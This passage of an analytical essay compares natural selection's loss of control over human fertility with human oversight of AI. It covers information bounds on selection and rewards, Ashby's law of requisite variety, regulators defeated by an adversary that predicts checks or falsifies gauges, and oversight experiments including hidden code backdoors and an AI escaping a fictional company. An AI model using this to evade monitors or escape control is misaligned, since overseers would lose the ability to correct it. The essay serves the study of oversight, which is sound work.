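One reader called this group selection under another name. The Price equation, a standard formula for how the average of a trait changes under selection, compares each individual's number of offspring with the population's average. If everybody has twice as many offspring, the comparison stays the same, so total existence doesn't affect the result. Another reader pointed out that survival and expansion help with almost any goal, so people would be expected to want them. An AI system might also be very good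 at continuing to exist without doing anything its makers wanted.

There may be no right answer about which measure to use. Byrnes says that if people one day replaced DNA with some tougher molecule, Ev might be delighted or horrified, depending on what she had in mind when she designed them. Many different goals would have led her to design the same humans. Whether natural selection has kept control therefore depends on how far people may fall short of maximum reproduction. Selection has kept control so far if that only requires the species to survive, but it had already lost control in twentieth-century Sweden if people must leave nearly as many descendants as they could.

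### How a practice that lowers fertility can spread

The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote in *On Human Nature* (1978) that genes hold culture on a leash. He thought the leash was very long, but that people's values would in the end be constrained by their effects on the human gene pool. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution, gave culture more independence in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), where they treated it as a second system of inheritance with its own selection. They later accepted Wilson's image, but compared culture to a dog so big and clever that it was often hard to tell whether genes or culture was leading.

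Selection could produce such a dog because copying other people is usually useful. Working everything out for yourself is slow and dangerous. It is also hard to know which of a successful hunter's habits make him successful, so it is practical to copy many of them. But people who learn this way also pick up habits that do them no good, as Colleran describes. For most of human history, successful people also tended to have more children, so copying them rarely reduced anyone's reproductive fitness.

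Boyd and Richerson argued that competition for status can break this connection. Far fewer people can run a company than can become parents, and those who compete for such positions may put off having children or have fewer. The winners are more visible than the parents of large families. Teachers, for example, spend their careers in front of other people's children and show by their own lives what education can bring.

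A little arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that women who follow the usual practice raise *n* daughters each, women who prefer small families raise *m*, and daughters start out with their mothers' preference. Each woman with the small-family preference also wins over *c* daughters of other women. While the preference is rare, its share of the population changes in each generation by a factor of

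(*m* + *c*) / *n*

so it spreads if *c* is greater than *n* − *m*. If *n* is 2 and *m* is 1, a woman who prefers a small family needs to influence only one other girl in her lifetime for the preference to hold its share. A teacher might have a thousand pupils. If she wins over three, the factor is 2, and a preference that starts with one woman in a thousand reaches about one in 30 after five generations. If she wins over nobody, it falls to one in 32,000.

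The number of girls that each woman influences may depend on culture. Ihara and Feldman's 2004 model, which Colleran reviews, follows two preferences, one for education and one for small families. It assumes that parents are slightly more likely to pass on a preference for education than a lack of that preference. Education then becomes more common, and children in an educated society learn more from teachers and less from their parents. As a result, the preference for small families spreads faster than it could through parents alone. In the formula, *c* rises even though nobody has promoted small families.

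Conformity can stop a preference for low fertility from spreading. If people mostly copy the majority, a rare preference wins fewer converts than its share of the population would suggest, and it may never spread. Kendal and colleagues added both conformity and selection to a similar model in 2005 and found that a preference for low fertility could spread even when selection strongly favoured large families, provided that people learned a lot from their peers and conformed only weakly.

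The formula also shows why monasticism limits its own growth. Monks raise no children, so *m* is zero and every new monk has to be another man's son. Suppose each man outside the order raises one son. If one man in a hundred is a monk, there are 99 boys for every monk. If half of all men are monks, there is one boy for each, and the order has to recruit every boy to keep up its numbers. The Shakers, a celibate American Christian sect, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have since dwindled to a handful.

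A modern low-fertility culture differs because its members raise some children of their own and can influence many more through schools and mass media. It can therefore grow until it includes nearly everybody. But then few outsiders are left to recruit, and with fewer than two children per couple its numbers must fall.

### Whether faster culture weakened the control

Mowshowitz blames the speed of cultural change. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), Charles Perreault tested the common belief that culture changes faster than biology by comparing changes in human technologies in the archaeological record with changes in the bodies of animals. Change looks faster when measured over shorter periods, because reversals can cancel it out over longer ones. If a style of pot widens by a tenth over one century and narrows back over the next, someone who measures only at the start and end of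 those two centuries sees no change. Recent technologies tend to be measured at shorter intervals, which exaggerates their speed. Perreault corrected for this and for the length of each species' generations, and still found that culture changed faster.

That is firmer evidence than Pope's estimate that culture gathers information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. But rapid change in the shape of tools needn't mean rapid change in preferences about family size. The birth rate is more relevant. According to bne IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026), the world average has fallen from almost 5 children per woman in 1950 to 2.2. If Goodman and colleagues' result holds more widely, selection favoured higher birth rates during that time, so it can't have caused the fall.

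But speed alone wouldn't free culture from selection. If children learned only from their parents, *c* would be zero, and a practice that halved the number of children people had would lose half its share in every generation, however quickly other customs changed. Such a practice can spread only if people learn from someone other than their parents. Newson and colleagues, whose work Colleran also reviews, suggest that relatives encourage each other to have children slightly more than unrelated people do. In a village of relatives, this weak bias and natural selection together could keep large families normal. When people move to cities and spend their days with strangers, they hear less of that encouragement.

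Rapid change does make learning from people other than one's parents more attractive. In a society that hardly changes, a mother's advice is still useful when her daughter grows up, and it is much the same as everyone else's. When work and schooling change within a generation, her advice may be out of date, so her daughter has more reason to copy her peers. This supports a version of Mowshowitz's claim in which rapid change weakened selection's control by making parents less influential. In the toy model of correction, selection still acts only once a generation, but culture can move further from fitness between corrections.

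Modern contraceptives surely make it easier to have a small family, but they don't explain why people want one. Contraception is the obvious rival explanation because, if people want sex more than children, better contraceptives would reduce fertility without any change in what people learn from each other. But contraceptives are not new. Cannell dates the earliest equivalents of condoms to at least 5,000 years ago, and Colleran notes that withdrawal, which requires no technology, played a critical part in many fertility declines. In sub-Saharan Africa, women who use contraception often have more children than women who don't, because some couples use it to space births instead of stopping them.

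Better child survival explains more. Where half of all children die before adulthood, a woman has to give birth to four to raise two adults, compared with just over two where 98 per cent survive. Falling mortality could account for a drop from four births to two without any change in the family size parents want, but it doesn't explain a drop to well below two. And people maximising their fitness would have raised four adults instead of two.

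Rising incomes and the cost of children are harder to separate from culture. Parents in a modern economy can spend almost any amount on a child's education, and the Swedish data suggest that this spending helps the child's career. In 2013, Shenk and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation for fertility decline and found stronger support for economic models. But the relationship between wealth and family size varies. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that women of higher social position in a Chilean cohort had fewer children, whereas *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* found that shorter parents, who were probably poorer, were more likely to stop having children early, perhaps because they couldn't afford more.

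Some of the decline may be involuntary. *Current global status of male reproductive health* lists pollutants that damage fertility alongside contraception, education and housing costs, and suggests that fertility treatment may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. It also attributes the fall in births to personal choices as well as rising infertility.

Colleran's strongest evidence for cultural influence is how fertility decline spreads. It usually begins among educated people, then reaches neighbouring groups at lower and lower levels of economic development, especially groups that share a language or religion with those already affected. If only income mattered, fertility in each group would start to fall at the same level of income. Researchers have found strong signs of social influence where the decline is well under way, such as rural Poland, but much weaker signs where it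 is just beginning. Economic changes may therefore start a decline that imitation later speeds up.

Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, who include the Amish, offer a rough test of whether learning from outsiders lowers fertility. They live close to modern hospitals and shops that sell contraceptives but keep a good deal of cultural distance from their neighbours. They have large families, as we would expect if learning from outsiders lowers fertility. But Amish children also leave school early and help on farms, so they cost their parents less, which could also explain the large families.

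Economists and cultural theorists may also be describing the same cause at different stages. A couple may stop at two children because university is expensive, but they face that cost only because they learned from other people that their children should go. Colleran warns against treating education and the economy as outside forces, since both are themselves products of culture. It is therefore plausible that faster cultural change weakened selection's control, but nobody has shown that it had a larger effect than falling mortality and rising costs.

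### Whether populations will shrink

A population replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman in countries where few people die young. The figure is above 2 because some girls die before they can have children and slightly more boys than girls are born. In its most recent full set of projections, from 2024, the United Nations puts world fertility at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990.

Over half of all countries and areas already have fertility rates below 2.1 births per woman, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*. The UN still expects the world's population to grow for decades because so many people are young. It projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports that the forecast for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one the UN made a decade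 earlier.

Newer estimates are lower still. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think that world fertility has already fallen below replacement and that the population will peak in 2056. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, they are cautious about the date because the gap is only a few hundredths of a child per woman, which may be smaller than the error in the statistics. They care more about the direction, and say that fertility is falling especially quickly in middle-income countries.

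A population decline of 1 per cent by 2100 would be little evidence that humans had escaped natural selection. The worrying case is fertility staying low for centuries. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before, so a population of 10 billion would fall below 1 billion in six generations. Whether fertility could stay low for that long depends on how selection acts on the people who still have large families.

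### Whether selection will restore large families

People with many children contribute more to the next generation, so if their children also tend to have large families, average fertility should eventually rise again. Jason Collins and Lionel Page made this argument in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019). UN forecasters assume that fertility in countries where it has already fallen will settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead assumed that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large or small families. They projected that fertility would rise over time and that the world's population would grow larger than the UN expected.

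Arenberg and colleagues replied in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022). They accept that children resemble their parents in family size but argue that the resemblance may be too weak to sustain population growth. Some children of large families choose small ones, and if enough of them do, the high-fertility group can't grow however many children it has. The group's birth rate may also fall, and Arenberg and colleagues point out that fertility is declining even in many high-fertility groups and is already below replacement in some.

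The resemblance is weak, and this matters a great deal. Suppose that 1 per cent of women belong to a group whose members raise two daughters each, that all other women raise 0.7 each, and that nobody joins the group from outside. The group grows only if more than half of its daughters stay. The table shows what happens to a population that starts at 100, assuming a generation lasts 28 years.

| Share of daughters who keep the group's way of life | Lowest total population | When the group becomes a majority |
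|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 40, after about 110 years | After about 140 years |
| 70 per cent | 26, after about 170 years | After about 280 years |
| 45 per cent | No lowest point, because it keeps falling | Never |

The Amish keep most of their children in the community, so the first two rows describe them better than the last. But a group that has grown from 1 per cent of a country to half of it may not be able to stay separate from the outside world or find farmland for everyone. Any group's customs may also change over two or three centuries.

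Colleran reviews a model by Kolk and colleagues in which whether low fertility lasts depends on how fast culture changes. In the first version, children closely follow their parents' preferences. Low fertility spreads for a while, but people who prefer large families inevitably take over, even though 80 per cent of the population starts out preferring small ones. In the second version, children often acquire different preferences from their parents, because new ways of life that go with small families keep appearing. Low fertility can then last, but Kolk and colleagues predict that this requires a continuously high rate of such innovation.

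If they are right, Mowshowitz's distinction between slow and fast culture also applies to the future. Selection would restore large families if a society's ways of life stopped changing, but not if each generation found new reasons to have few children. Even in the second case, genes that make people want children more strongly could become common, since a new hobby or career might tempt their carriers less. Goodman and colleagues' result implies that selection would favour such genes in a society like Sweden's, but nobody knows how much they could raise fertility, or whether they could spread before culture changed again.

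## Whether relative optimisation power decides who controls whom

Whether genes for wanting children could spread before culture changed again depends partly on how much natural selection can achieve in one generation. Pope's ratio of a billion to one counts steps, so it doesn't help here. Selection, training and a human overseer can be roughly compared in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. Relative power measured this way doesn't decide who is in control, because a process can keep control while supplying very few bits or lose it despite supplying many.

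### How much information selection adds

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured the information in a genome by how unlikely it is to arise by chance, so a genome that would arise once in 1,024 tries contains ten bits. He showed that selection adds information in proportion to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. His estimate of that loss, 0.199, equals about 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, animals would have gained about 140 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, which fits Kimura's total of the order of 100 million.

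Later estimates were also low. Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) restates his 1995 limit, under which the information expressed in any part of an organism typically grows by a small fraction of a bit per generation. Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts the selection pressure on mammals at roughly one bit per generation, shared among all the genetic variants under selection. By these estimates, selection could hardly respond to culture.

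The physicist David MacKay disputed Worden's limit in 1999, arguing that sex makes selection much faster. In his model, a genome has *G* sites, each good or bad, and fitness depends on how many are good. Sex shuffles the parents' genes, so the number of good sites varies between offspring by roughly √*G*, which is 10,000 for a genome with 100 million sites. If only the better half of each generation breeds, the species gains a fair fraction of √*G* good sites in one generation.

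Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general bound. They define information as the difference, in bits, between how populations turn out with selection and how they would turn out without it. The gain in one generation is on average at most

*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the population size and *k* is 2 if selection acts on both parents or 1 if there is only one parent. *C* measures how much fitness varies. It is the sum, over all genotypes, of *x* × *w* × log₂ *w*, where *x* is the genotype's share of the population and *w* is its fitness relative to the average.

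Suppose half of a population of 10,000 has 10 per cent more offspring than average and the other half has 10 per cent fewer. *C* is then about 0.0072 bits. The older limits allow a gain of roughly that size, but the new bound is 2 × 10,000 × 0.0072, or 144 bits.

The older limits were so strict because their calculations left out chance. If only one plant in 1,024 carries a mutation and a breeder breeds from that plant alone, the whole next generation has the mutation. Without her, it would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking over, so she has supplied ten bits, and *C* is also ten. Gentle selection is far more efficient, because it only raises the mutation's chance of taking over and relies on random variation in reproduction to spread it. At best it gains *N* bits for each bit of *C*.

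For a population of 10,000 with a modest *C* of 0.03, the upper bound is 600 bits per generation, which is enough to specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues doubt that selection ever achieved this, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. Nobody has measured how close human evolution comes to the bound.

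Selection also has to keep what it has gained, because mutation constantly degrades it. In one of the paper's simulations, 40 individuals each had 1,000 sites, and a good variant at any site raised fitness by 1 per cent. Selection was so weak that a typical site carried the good variant only about two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time by chance. But across 1,000 sites that makes about 670 good variants, a total chance would almost never produce. Selection maintained 88 bits of information about the trait with a *C* of only 0.0012 per generation.

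A weak outer process can therefore keep a trait very far from where chance would leave it. But in that simulation, a new mutation arises at any one site only about once every 50 generations, while culture can change how a trait affects fitness within a single generation.

### How much information a reward carries

Developers can give a model feedback far more often than once a generation, but each piece of feedback may contain very little. Consider reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward, where the model learns only whether a whole attempt, or episode, succeeded. If the chance of success is *p*, the result carries on average

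−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits, which is never more than one. A rare success is very informative, but most episodes end in a failure that everyone expected.

| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 per cent | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1 per cent | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

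The formula doesn't include the number of steps, so a model that succeeds once in 100 attempts gets 0.08 bits per episode whether it takes ten steps or 10,000.

Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's example of a network learning the video game Pong. The network plays 100 games of 200 moves each and wins 12. Training then makes all 2,400 moves from the games it won more likely and all 17,600 from the games it lost less likely, including the good ones. By the formula above, the 100 results contain about 53 bits, which training spreads over 20,000 moves. The method works because good moves are slightly more common in games the network wins, so the errors average out over thousands of games.

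Several writers applied this arithmetic to language models in 2025. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that switching from predicting text to learning from such rewards cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the reduction is greatest early in training, when the model rarely succeeds.

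In *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman and his colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab calculated that the rewards from 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits of information. They found that training a small add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the model. We would expect this if the rewards contain too little information to need more parameters.

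But a small amount of information can change behaviour a great deal. If a model can already write in English and French, one bit can determine which language it answers in, and that bit affects every word it writes. Training on text has given language models a huge range of possible behaviours, and rewards mostly select among them. So we can't infer from a low bit count that an outer process has little influence.

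The relevance of the bits matters more than their number. In the maze where every door was red, an agent that sought doors and an agent that sought red things would have earned identical rewards, so a million episodes would have given no information about which objective the agent had learned. A single maze with a blue door and a red ball could have settled the question with one bit. To control what a model aims at, developers need tests on which the intended objective and the likely wrong ones give different results.

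Richer feedback raises the limit. A score with 1,024 equally likely values carries ten bits, and separate pass/fail grades for 100 steps can carry up to 100 bits. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use even richer feedback in written form, such as a program's error messages. They show the model the feedback on its attempt, record its revised predictions, and train it to make those predictions without the feedback.

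Richer feedback may reward the wrong thing. Branwen describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained agents to play a team game of capture the flag. Wins and losses were too sparse to learn from, so the agents learned from points they earned during play. But an agent can collect plenty of points while its team loses, so DeepMind added an outer process that compared 30 agents by their match results and replaced the worst with altered copies of better ones. While the agents learned quickly from the points, this process slowly corrected how much they valued different points.

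### The law of requisite variety

Information about a problem helps an overseer only if the overseer can act on it. In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication), worked out how many different responses a regulator needs. In the table below, eight equally likely disturbances can hit a system, and the regulator has two possible responses.

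| Disturbance | Outcome with response A | Outcome with response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | b | f |
| 3 | c | g |
| 4 | d | h |
| 5 | e | a |
| 6 | f | b |
| 7 | g | c |
| 8 | h | d |

A regulator that always chooses A can get any of the eight outcomes. If it chooses A for disturbances 1 to 4 and B for the rest, it gets only a, b, c and d. It can't get fewer than four outcomes, because it must use one of its responses for at least four disturbances, and those four produce four different outcomes. Eight equally likely disturbances amount to three bits of uncertainty, and the choice between two responses can remove only one, so two bits remain. To get the same outcome every time, the regulator would need eight responses. Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety.

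A capable AI system can do far more things than its overseer has responses to, which is a problem if the overseer needs a single outcome. But the overseer may be able to accept several. If outcomes a, b, c and d are all within the tolerance, two responses are enough.

The law also assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, meaning that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when the response stays the same. If we add a response C that leads to outcome z whatever the disturbance, the regulator can get z every time by always choosing C, without any information about the disturbance. Switching a machine off or locking it in a room is close to this, because the result is much the same whatever the machine was about to do. An overseer who couldn't steer a system through each of its decisions might still be able to stop it, although the resulting outcome may be useless.

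Where the condition holds, the regulator also needs the right information. To get four outcomes from the table, it needs only one bit of information, which is whether the disturbance is in the top half or the bottom half. If it instead has the bit for whether the disturbance is odd or even, and chooses A for odd and B for even, it gets a, f, c, h, e, b, g and d, which is all eight outcomes again. It then controls nothing, even though it has as much information and as many responses as before.

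### Whether a regulator needs a model

Ashby and Roger Conant's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, proves a much weaker result than its title, which seems to rule out control by an overseer who doesn't understand the system. The theorem concerns regulators that try to make the outcome predictable. It shows that the simplest regulator that does this as well as possible always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses are a function of the system's states. By that standard, a regulator that always does the same thing is also a model, if that happens to work best.

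In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth tried to repair the theorem. His regulator receives data about the system instead of seeing its state directly, and it has to store what it needs in a limited memory before it learns which task it faces. A doctor is in a similar position when she reads a patient's records and writes a short note for a colleague without knowing what the colleague will have to decide. If two possible records point to different illnesses and the note doesn't distinguish them, the colleague will do worse on at least one possible decision. If the possible decisions are varied enough, the shortest note that always leads to the best choice must contain everything the records imply about how likely each illness is, so it deserves to be called a model of the patient.

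Under the repaired theorem, a regulator needs a detailed model only if it has many possible tasks. A thermostat has one task and only needs to detect whether the room is too cold. The overseer in Overman and Bayati's grid could likewise keep an agent out of the lava without knowing where the agent was going. Like the doctor, an overseer who must decide whether any given action by a general-purpose system serves human interests needs to understand a great deal.

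### Governors and opponents

A steam engine's governor regulates the engine even though it is far too weak to hold it back by force. Two metal balls hang from a shaft that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and pull a lever that partly closes the steam valve, and when it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. This works because the governor senses the engine's speed and controls the steam that drives it. So a regulator doesn't need as much power as the process it controls, but it does need relevant information and authority, meaning the ability to change something that process depends on.

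Even then, control can fail. James Clerk Maxwell analysed governors in 1868 because some of them made engines swing between too fast and too slow instead of settling at a steady speed. A correction that arrives late or is too strong can make the next error worse.

The governor is a poor guide to AI in one respect, because the engine doesn't work against it. The engine doesn't learn where the valve is, or run at a safe speed only while the governor is measuring it. Changes in load and steam pressure disturb the engine's speed, but they don't depend on what the governor will do next.

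In Ashby's table, the winner depends on who moves last and who controls the measurements, even when both sides have the same options. Suppose an opponent picks the disturbance and wants outcome h. If the regulator sees the disturbance before responding, the opponent can never get h, because the regulator answers 4 with A and 8 with B, and both lead to d. If the regulator has to respond first, the opponent sees the response and gets h by picking 8 against A or 4 against B. An opponent that can falsify the regulator's gauge also gets h, by choosing 8 and making the gauge read 1.

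An AI system that only makes mistakes is like the engine, and modest supervision may be enough to correct it. But a system that predicts its overseer's checks and tries to avoid them is like the opponent, and giving the overseer more responses helps very little unless the overseer can also see what the system has done.

### Where slow selection restrains faster processes

Brains, tumours and selfish genes are something like opponents of natural selection, because each changes faster than a species does or gains by harming the animal that carries it. Selection has still restrained all three fairly well for a very long time.

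Kulveit noted that evolution kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours. This is a problem for any argument that relies only on the ratio of steps, because a chimpanzee's brain also makes a vast number of updates in each generation, yet chimpanzees don't stop having offspring to pursue other interests. A chimpanzee's inborn drives direct its learning from moment to moment, and habits that reduce its fitness mostly die with it.

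This control depends on the environment not changing too fast. Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest horizon, which used to be the sea but is now often a row of hotels. Male jewel beetles in Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and texture resemble those of a very large female. In both cases the drive still works as selection built it, but following it no longer reliably increases fitness.

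Learning can also hide faults from selection. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992) describes a simulated world in which creatures both evolved and learned. One long-lived population eventually died out, which the paper attributes partly to "shielding", where good behaviour from one source protects defective genes for another source. For example, if animals learn to avoid a predator, selection no longer removes genes that weaken their inborn fear of it. An outer process that selects only on results can't detect a fault while something else compensates for it.

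Cancer is closer to a true opponent, because a tumour's cells vary and compete, and those that divide fastest or avoid the immune system leave the most descendants. This selection can produce a deadly tumour within a few years, in which time the species hardly evolves. Yet Branwen observes that a human body keeps trillions of cells cooperating for most of a lifetime, through an even larger number of divisions, and only a handful of cells ever start a cancer.

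Selection does this by favouring defences that act on the timescale of cells. A cell with badly damaged DNA often destroys itself within hours or days. Most cells can divide only a limited number of times, and the immune system kills some that look abnormal. Elephants have far more cells than people but don't get correspondingly more cancer, perhaps partly because they have about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells self-destruct, while people have one.

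Natural selection has made the body's defences against cancer good enough to protect reproduction, but not as good as we would like. About one person in five develops cancer, mostly after the age at which people have children, when it has little effect on how many descendants they leave.

A tumour also dies with its host, so its adaptations are lost and the next tumour has to start from healthy cells. Rare cancers keep their adaptations by spreading to new hosts. Tasmanian devils pass on a facial cancer when they bite each other, and it has killed most of the devils in many areas. A venereal tumour of dogs has outlived the dog it started in by thousands of years.

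Selfish genes are a different kind of threat, because they already pass from one generation to the next. A normal gene copy reaches half of an animal's offspring. Some genes reach more than half by changing the animal in ways that reduce its fitness, for instance by making it produce too many daughters. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued in 1971 that the other genes would suppress such a gene, because the damage harms them all and they greatly outnumber the selfish gene. He compared them to a parliament.

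Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this idea with mathematical models. Suppose a selfish gene reaches 75 per cent of the offspring of an animal with one copy, and reduces the number of offspring by 20 per cent. It spreads, because the extra share outweighs the loss. A gene that suppresses it also spreads, as long as suppression reduces the number of offspring by less than the selfish gene does. Suppression usually has only a small effect on the number of offspring, so any selfish gene that does serious harm tends to be suppressed. Selfish genes that do very little harm can survive, but selection favours stronger versions of them, which then do enough harm for suppressors to spread.

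They also worked out how far a trait would be from its best value on average, if new selfish genes kept appearing and suppressors kept catching up with them:

*k* × [θ / (1 − θ)] × [ρ_D / ρ_S]

Here *k* is the distortion that an unsuppressed selfish gene causes, and θ is the share of the genome that would benefit from the distortion. The rates at which a given site produces new selfish genes and new suppressors are ρ_D and ρ_S. In women, about 4 per cent of the genome would gain from a bias towards daughters. If *k* is 0.6 and the two rates are equal, the average distortion is 0.025. If half of the genome gained, the average distortion would be 0.6, and suppression would achieve nothing on average. Doubling the overall mutation rate doesn't change the average distortion, because new selfish genes and new suppressors both arise twice as fast. Similarly, the peak in the toy model of correction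 stayed the same when the inner process and the corrections both became ten times faster.

There is good evidence for the theory in animals. Laboratory fruit flies evolved suppressors after researchers exposed them to a selfish gene on the X chromosome. A suppressor of another kind of sex-ratio distorter spread through a population in about five generations. When biologists cross different species of fruit fly, the offspring sometimes have skewed sex ratios, presumably because the cross separates old selfish genes from their suppressors.

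Scott and West don't claim that suppression always wins, and they leave out selfish genes that spread without altering any of the animal's traits. *Ancient gene drives* describes selfish genes that have neither taken over nor disappeared, though they may be hundreds of thousands of years old, which suggests that a damaging minority can survive for a very long time inside a system that mostly works.

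The slow process doesn't restrain the fast one by itself in any of these cases. Selection takes thousands of generations to build a drive or a defence against cancer, but the drive or defence then acts within seconds or days. Suppressor genes evolve at about the same speed as the selfish genes they suppress. The evidence therefore suggests that a slow process can control a fast opponent by building fast mechanisms in advance, but it doesn't show that slow corrections alone can do so.

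### What culture lacks

In Branwen's general description of such arrangements, the outer process selects on outcomes that nobody can fake forever, such as death or bankruptcy, but it is slow and provides very little information. A company may make billions of decisions before it goes bankrupt, and the bankruptcy doesn't reveal which of them caused it. The inner process learns much faster from signals such as daily sales, which can be misleading. If the inner process goes badly wrong, the outer one eventually removes it and keeps a competitor that did better.

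One of Branwen's examples is pain. People can plan decades ahead, and a perfect planner might need only a painless warning that its hand was burning. Researchers once tried to provide such warnings for people with leprosy or diabetes who could no longer feel injuries, using gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. The researchers then added electric shocks, but some patients switched the device off before doing something dangerous and switched it on again afterwards. Real pain protects people because they can't switch it off, whereas these devices gave accurate warnings that the wearer could ignore or disable.

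Culture has nothing comparable. A couple who decide against a third child feel no pain from the lost fitness, and may feel relief. Inherited drives influence which customs people adopt, so a custom of not eating would never spread, but they do little to stop a custom of having small families.

Selection between whole cultures is too weak to make up for this. Branwen points out that large cultures often last for thousands of years, and that the death of one has little to do with most of its beliefs and practices. If one culture in a hundred disappeared each century, the formula for pass/fail rewards would give about 0.08 bits per culture per century, spread over everything its members do. Customs also change so quickly that the survivors may soon lose whatever made them successful. Companies have a similar problem, because a successful one can't produce an exact copy of itself.

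Culture does better where feedback is quick and clear. Branwen contrasts farming, in which a bad method leads to a poor harvest within the year, with traditional medicine, in which most patients recover or die whatever the healer does. Farmers' methods became reasonably good, though far from the best possible, while most remedies never worked. The effect of small families on a population takes generations to appear, so people get even less feedback on family size than healers got on remedies.

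Culture also outlives the people who carry it, as the contagious tumours of dogs and Tasmanian devils outlive their hosts. Unlike the tumours, culture benefits its carriers in many ways.

Branwen's account gives some reason to expect that an outer process will eventually correct a failure, because it can select whichever competitors did better. Sears, the American department-store chain, took decades to collapse, but its customers went elsewhere in the meantime. Correction requires a competitor that differs from the failure and survives it, however. Selection could rebuild a population from groups like the Amish only while such groups remain separate from the surrounding culture.

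## How oversight performs as the capability gap widens

Researchers have tried to measure how much weaker an overseer can be than the system it supervises by having weaker language models oversee stronger ones on tasks where the researchers already know the right answer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had 14 models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an adversary. They estimated by extrapolation that if the adversary were 400 rating points ahead, oversight would succeed between 9.4 and 51.7 per cent of the time, depending on the game.

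### General ability and skill at oversight

The ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. If an opponent's rating is *D* points higher than yours, your chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

so you win half of your games against an equal, 24 per cent against someone 200 points better, and 9.1 per cent against someone 400 points better.

Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. This measure is rough, because people may prefer an answer for its style. The researchers also calculated two ratings for each model in each game, one as the overseer and one as the adversary.

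"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" predicts that skill at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level *g*₁, a model plays badly and small improvements in general ability don't help. Between *g*₁ and a higher level *g*₂, its skill rises linearly, by α points for each point of general ability. Above *g*₂, more general ability doesn't improve its skill any further.

One test of this used a game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a count, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who says "16" is certain to win, because the opponent can only reach a number from 17 to 20, and the player can then say "21". The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning numbers. Models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings showed roughly the expected pattern, levelling off once a model was good enough to find the winning strategy.

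The slope α can differ between the two roles. If an adversary gains two points of skill for each point of general ability and an overseer gains one, raising both models' general ability by 100 points puts the overseer 100 points further behind in skill. Oversight can therefore get worse even if the gap in general ability stays the same.

| Game | The overseer wins if | Effect of general ability on skill | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
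|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify and vote out the one hidden killer | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5 per cent |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after hearing two debaters | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7 per cent |
| Backdoor Code | The adversary can't hide a working flaw in a program, or the overseer flags it | Both improve, adversaries much faster | 10.0 per cent |
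| Wargames | An AI fails to escape from a fictional company in five simulated months | Overseers improve, adversaries hardly do | 9.4 per cent |

Wargames has the lowest estimate even though only the overseers improved much with general ability. Improving faster doesn't help enough if the overseer starts from a poor position. The result also depends on a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped.

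### Chains of overseers

The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The weak overseer therefore doesn't have to face the strongest adversary directly. Nested oversight resembles amplification, in which each improved model helps supervise its successor.

Shorter steps are easier, but every one of them has to succeed. Suppose that skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability, and that an overseer has an advantage of *A* points over an adversary of equal general ability. If the total gap is *G* and the chain has *n* equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

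[1 / (1 + 10^((*G*/*n* − *A*)/400))]ⁿ

The table gives the results for three cases.

| Steps | Gap of 400, no advantage | Gap of 400, advantage of 400 | Gap of 1,200, advantage of 400 |
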